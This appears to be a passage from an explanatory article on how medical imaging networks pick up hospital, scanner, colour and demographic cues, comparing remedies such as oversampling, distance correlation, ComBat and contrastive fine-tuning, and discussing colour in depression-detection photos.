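| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial training and oversampling | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| **Distance correlation and oversampling** | **0.98** | **0.85** | **0.98** |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
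| Mutual information and oversampling | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and oversampling | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Without a remedy, the X-ray network did slightly worse than guessing. Oversampling produced almost all of the improvement on X-rays. Adding distance correlation raised the AUC by only 0.01, far less than the variation between runs. It helped more on the retinal scans, where it also made the results much more consistent.

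The researchers recommend combining distance correlation with oversampling, partly because it trains quickly. On X-rays, the combination took three minutes to train, compared with 52 minutes for mutual information alone. On digits, mutual information took more than eight hours.

Networks with similar AUCs can store different information. Müller and Berens tried to predict patients' sex from the numbers that the X-ray networks used for diagnosis. Their predictions were correct 85% of the time without a remedy, 67% with oversampling and 54% with the recommended combination, compared with 50% for guessing. A network may not use everything it stores, but one that still stores information about sex could start to rely on it if a developer later retrained it on biased data.

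The benefit of the remedies depended on how often the property matched the label in the training images. For digits, they made little difference until the match exceeded about 85%. At 98%, the best ones raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30. For retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90% and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%. For X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%, but adversarial training alone became less effective above 90%.

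None of the imposed properties was colour or average brightness. The artificial filter comes closest because it affects the whole image, but it changes fine patterns rather than tint. The benchmark also has no test set in which the strong link still holds. An untreated network would probably do well on such images, so the results do not show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by removing a cue that still works there.

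### Correcting large pretrained models

Many developers now build on large pretrained networks that they cannot afford to retrain. They can instead correct the numbers such a network produces, often with ComBat, a method that estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches these numbers and reverses the effect. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested ComBat with six pathology models on four datasets, while strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis. ComBat lowered the paper's combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 comparisons.

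A simpler correction, subtracting each hospital's average output, shows one way this can go wrong. Suppose 80% of hospital A's images and 20% of hospital B's show cancer, and a network outputs 1 for cancer and 0 for normal tissue at both. The averages are then 0.8 and 0.2. After subtraction, cancer at hospital A has a value of 0.2 and normal tissue at hospital B has a value of −0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4, even though there was no difference in appearance between the hospitals to correct. ComBat aims to preserve biological differences, but Carretero and colleagues suspect that it sometimes removed useful information too.

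Scanning the same tissue several times avoids this problem, because any difference between the scans must be technical. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) used such scans to train models that predict bowel cancer outcomes from the outputs of eight pretrained networks. They penalised the models for scoring the same tissue differently on different scanners.

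They then compared different slides and scans from the same patients. Ordinary models gave a patient the same classification 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the pretrained network. With the penalties, agreement rose above 93% for six of the eight networks. In a second task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the penalties also raised one network's AUC from 0.63 to 0.73.

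A model could maximise agreement by giving every patient the same score, so agreement alone is not enough. When Henriksen and colleagues increased the weight of the penalties, agreement kept improving, but accuracy eventually fell. The best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 across networks and tasks, so a developer would have to find it by testing.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses a similar idea to adjust the pretrained networks themselves. It trains a small set of additional weights on tissue stained with 13 procedures and scanned with seven scanners. The networks learn to produce similar numbers for the same spot in the tissue, whatever the stain or scanner.

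The study measured robustness using pairs of images that a network treats as similar. It counted pairs with the same tissue type from different hospitals, and pairs with different tissue types from the same hospital. The robustness score is the first group's share of the total, and its range across the seven networks rose from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91, with every network improving. The researchers also used this score to decide when to stop training, which favours a good result. But average accuracy on 38 separate classification tasks also improved for all seven networks. Several networks became worse at estimating how likely their answers were to be right.

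These methods have not solved the problem. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, evaluated 20 pretrained networks and found that corrections considerably reduced the risk of errors caused by technical differences but did not eliminate it. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, describes one such error, in which a model confidently classified clearly malignant tissue as normal because the sample came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

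### Cues nobody has labelled

Oversampling, adversarial training and disentangling all require a label for the cue in each training image. Brightness is easy to label because a program can compute it, but a developer who does not know that some clinics use purple ink cannot balance the images by ink.

When a method removes a known cue, the network may switch to another, as Hill's team found with its knee X-rays. Müller and Berens, who controlled only one property at a time, give the same warning. A network that can no longer use brightness might still identify the hospital from image size or sharpness.

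Some methods require developers to know less about the cue. For colour augmentation, they only need to suspect that colour could mislead the model. Bai and colleagues trained networks with outlines of lesions or with medical text, and both approaches directed the networks' attention towards the lesions. This could reduce reliance on a ruler or a coloured patch beside a mole, but not on a tint that also covers the mole.

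### When colour is worth keeping

Removing colour can make a model more reliable at new sites but worse at its task. If a developer randomly changes the hue of skin photos while training a jaundice model, yellow skin stops being useful evidence. A better approach would be to put a card of known colours in each photo and use it to correct for the lighting, which leaves the skin's own colour intact.

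How much accuracy a model loses without colour depends on the task. *Benefits of high-magnification and color information in computational pathology* describes networks trained on colour photographs and tested on grey versions. Their error rate rose by about 8% on the CIFAR-10 collection but hardly changed when they distinguished people from backgrounds. Part of the increase may have come from the grey images being unlike the training data, rather than from the loss of colour information itself. A fairer test would train one network on colour images and another on grey ones, then compare them on patients from hospitals not used in training.

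### What would remain in a social media photo?

A developer could convert every posted photo to greyscale and adjust it to the same average brightness. The three colour measures from the Instagram study would then be useless. A model might still recognise a filter from its contrast, or a night photo from its street lamps and dark windows. Recognising a night scene could be useful if depression affects what time people go out, but misleading if younger people post more photos at night.

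None of the photo studies described earlier measured how well a model could recognise depression after removing the influence of colour, filters and demographics together. Guntuku and colleagues adjusted individual image features for age and gender, but found no clear link between those features and survey scores. The large image network in the Brazilian study extracted some information about depression from students' posts, but the researchers did not test the network without colour.

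The closest evidence comes from MoodCapture's automatic photos. The model that used only the positions of points on the face, and so no colour, did better than the one based on demographics and survey time. This suggests that some photos contain information about symptoms beyond colour and demographics. But people hadn't posed for these photos or chosen to share them, and the facial model may have relied partly on how people held their phones.
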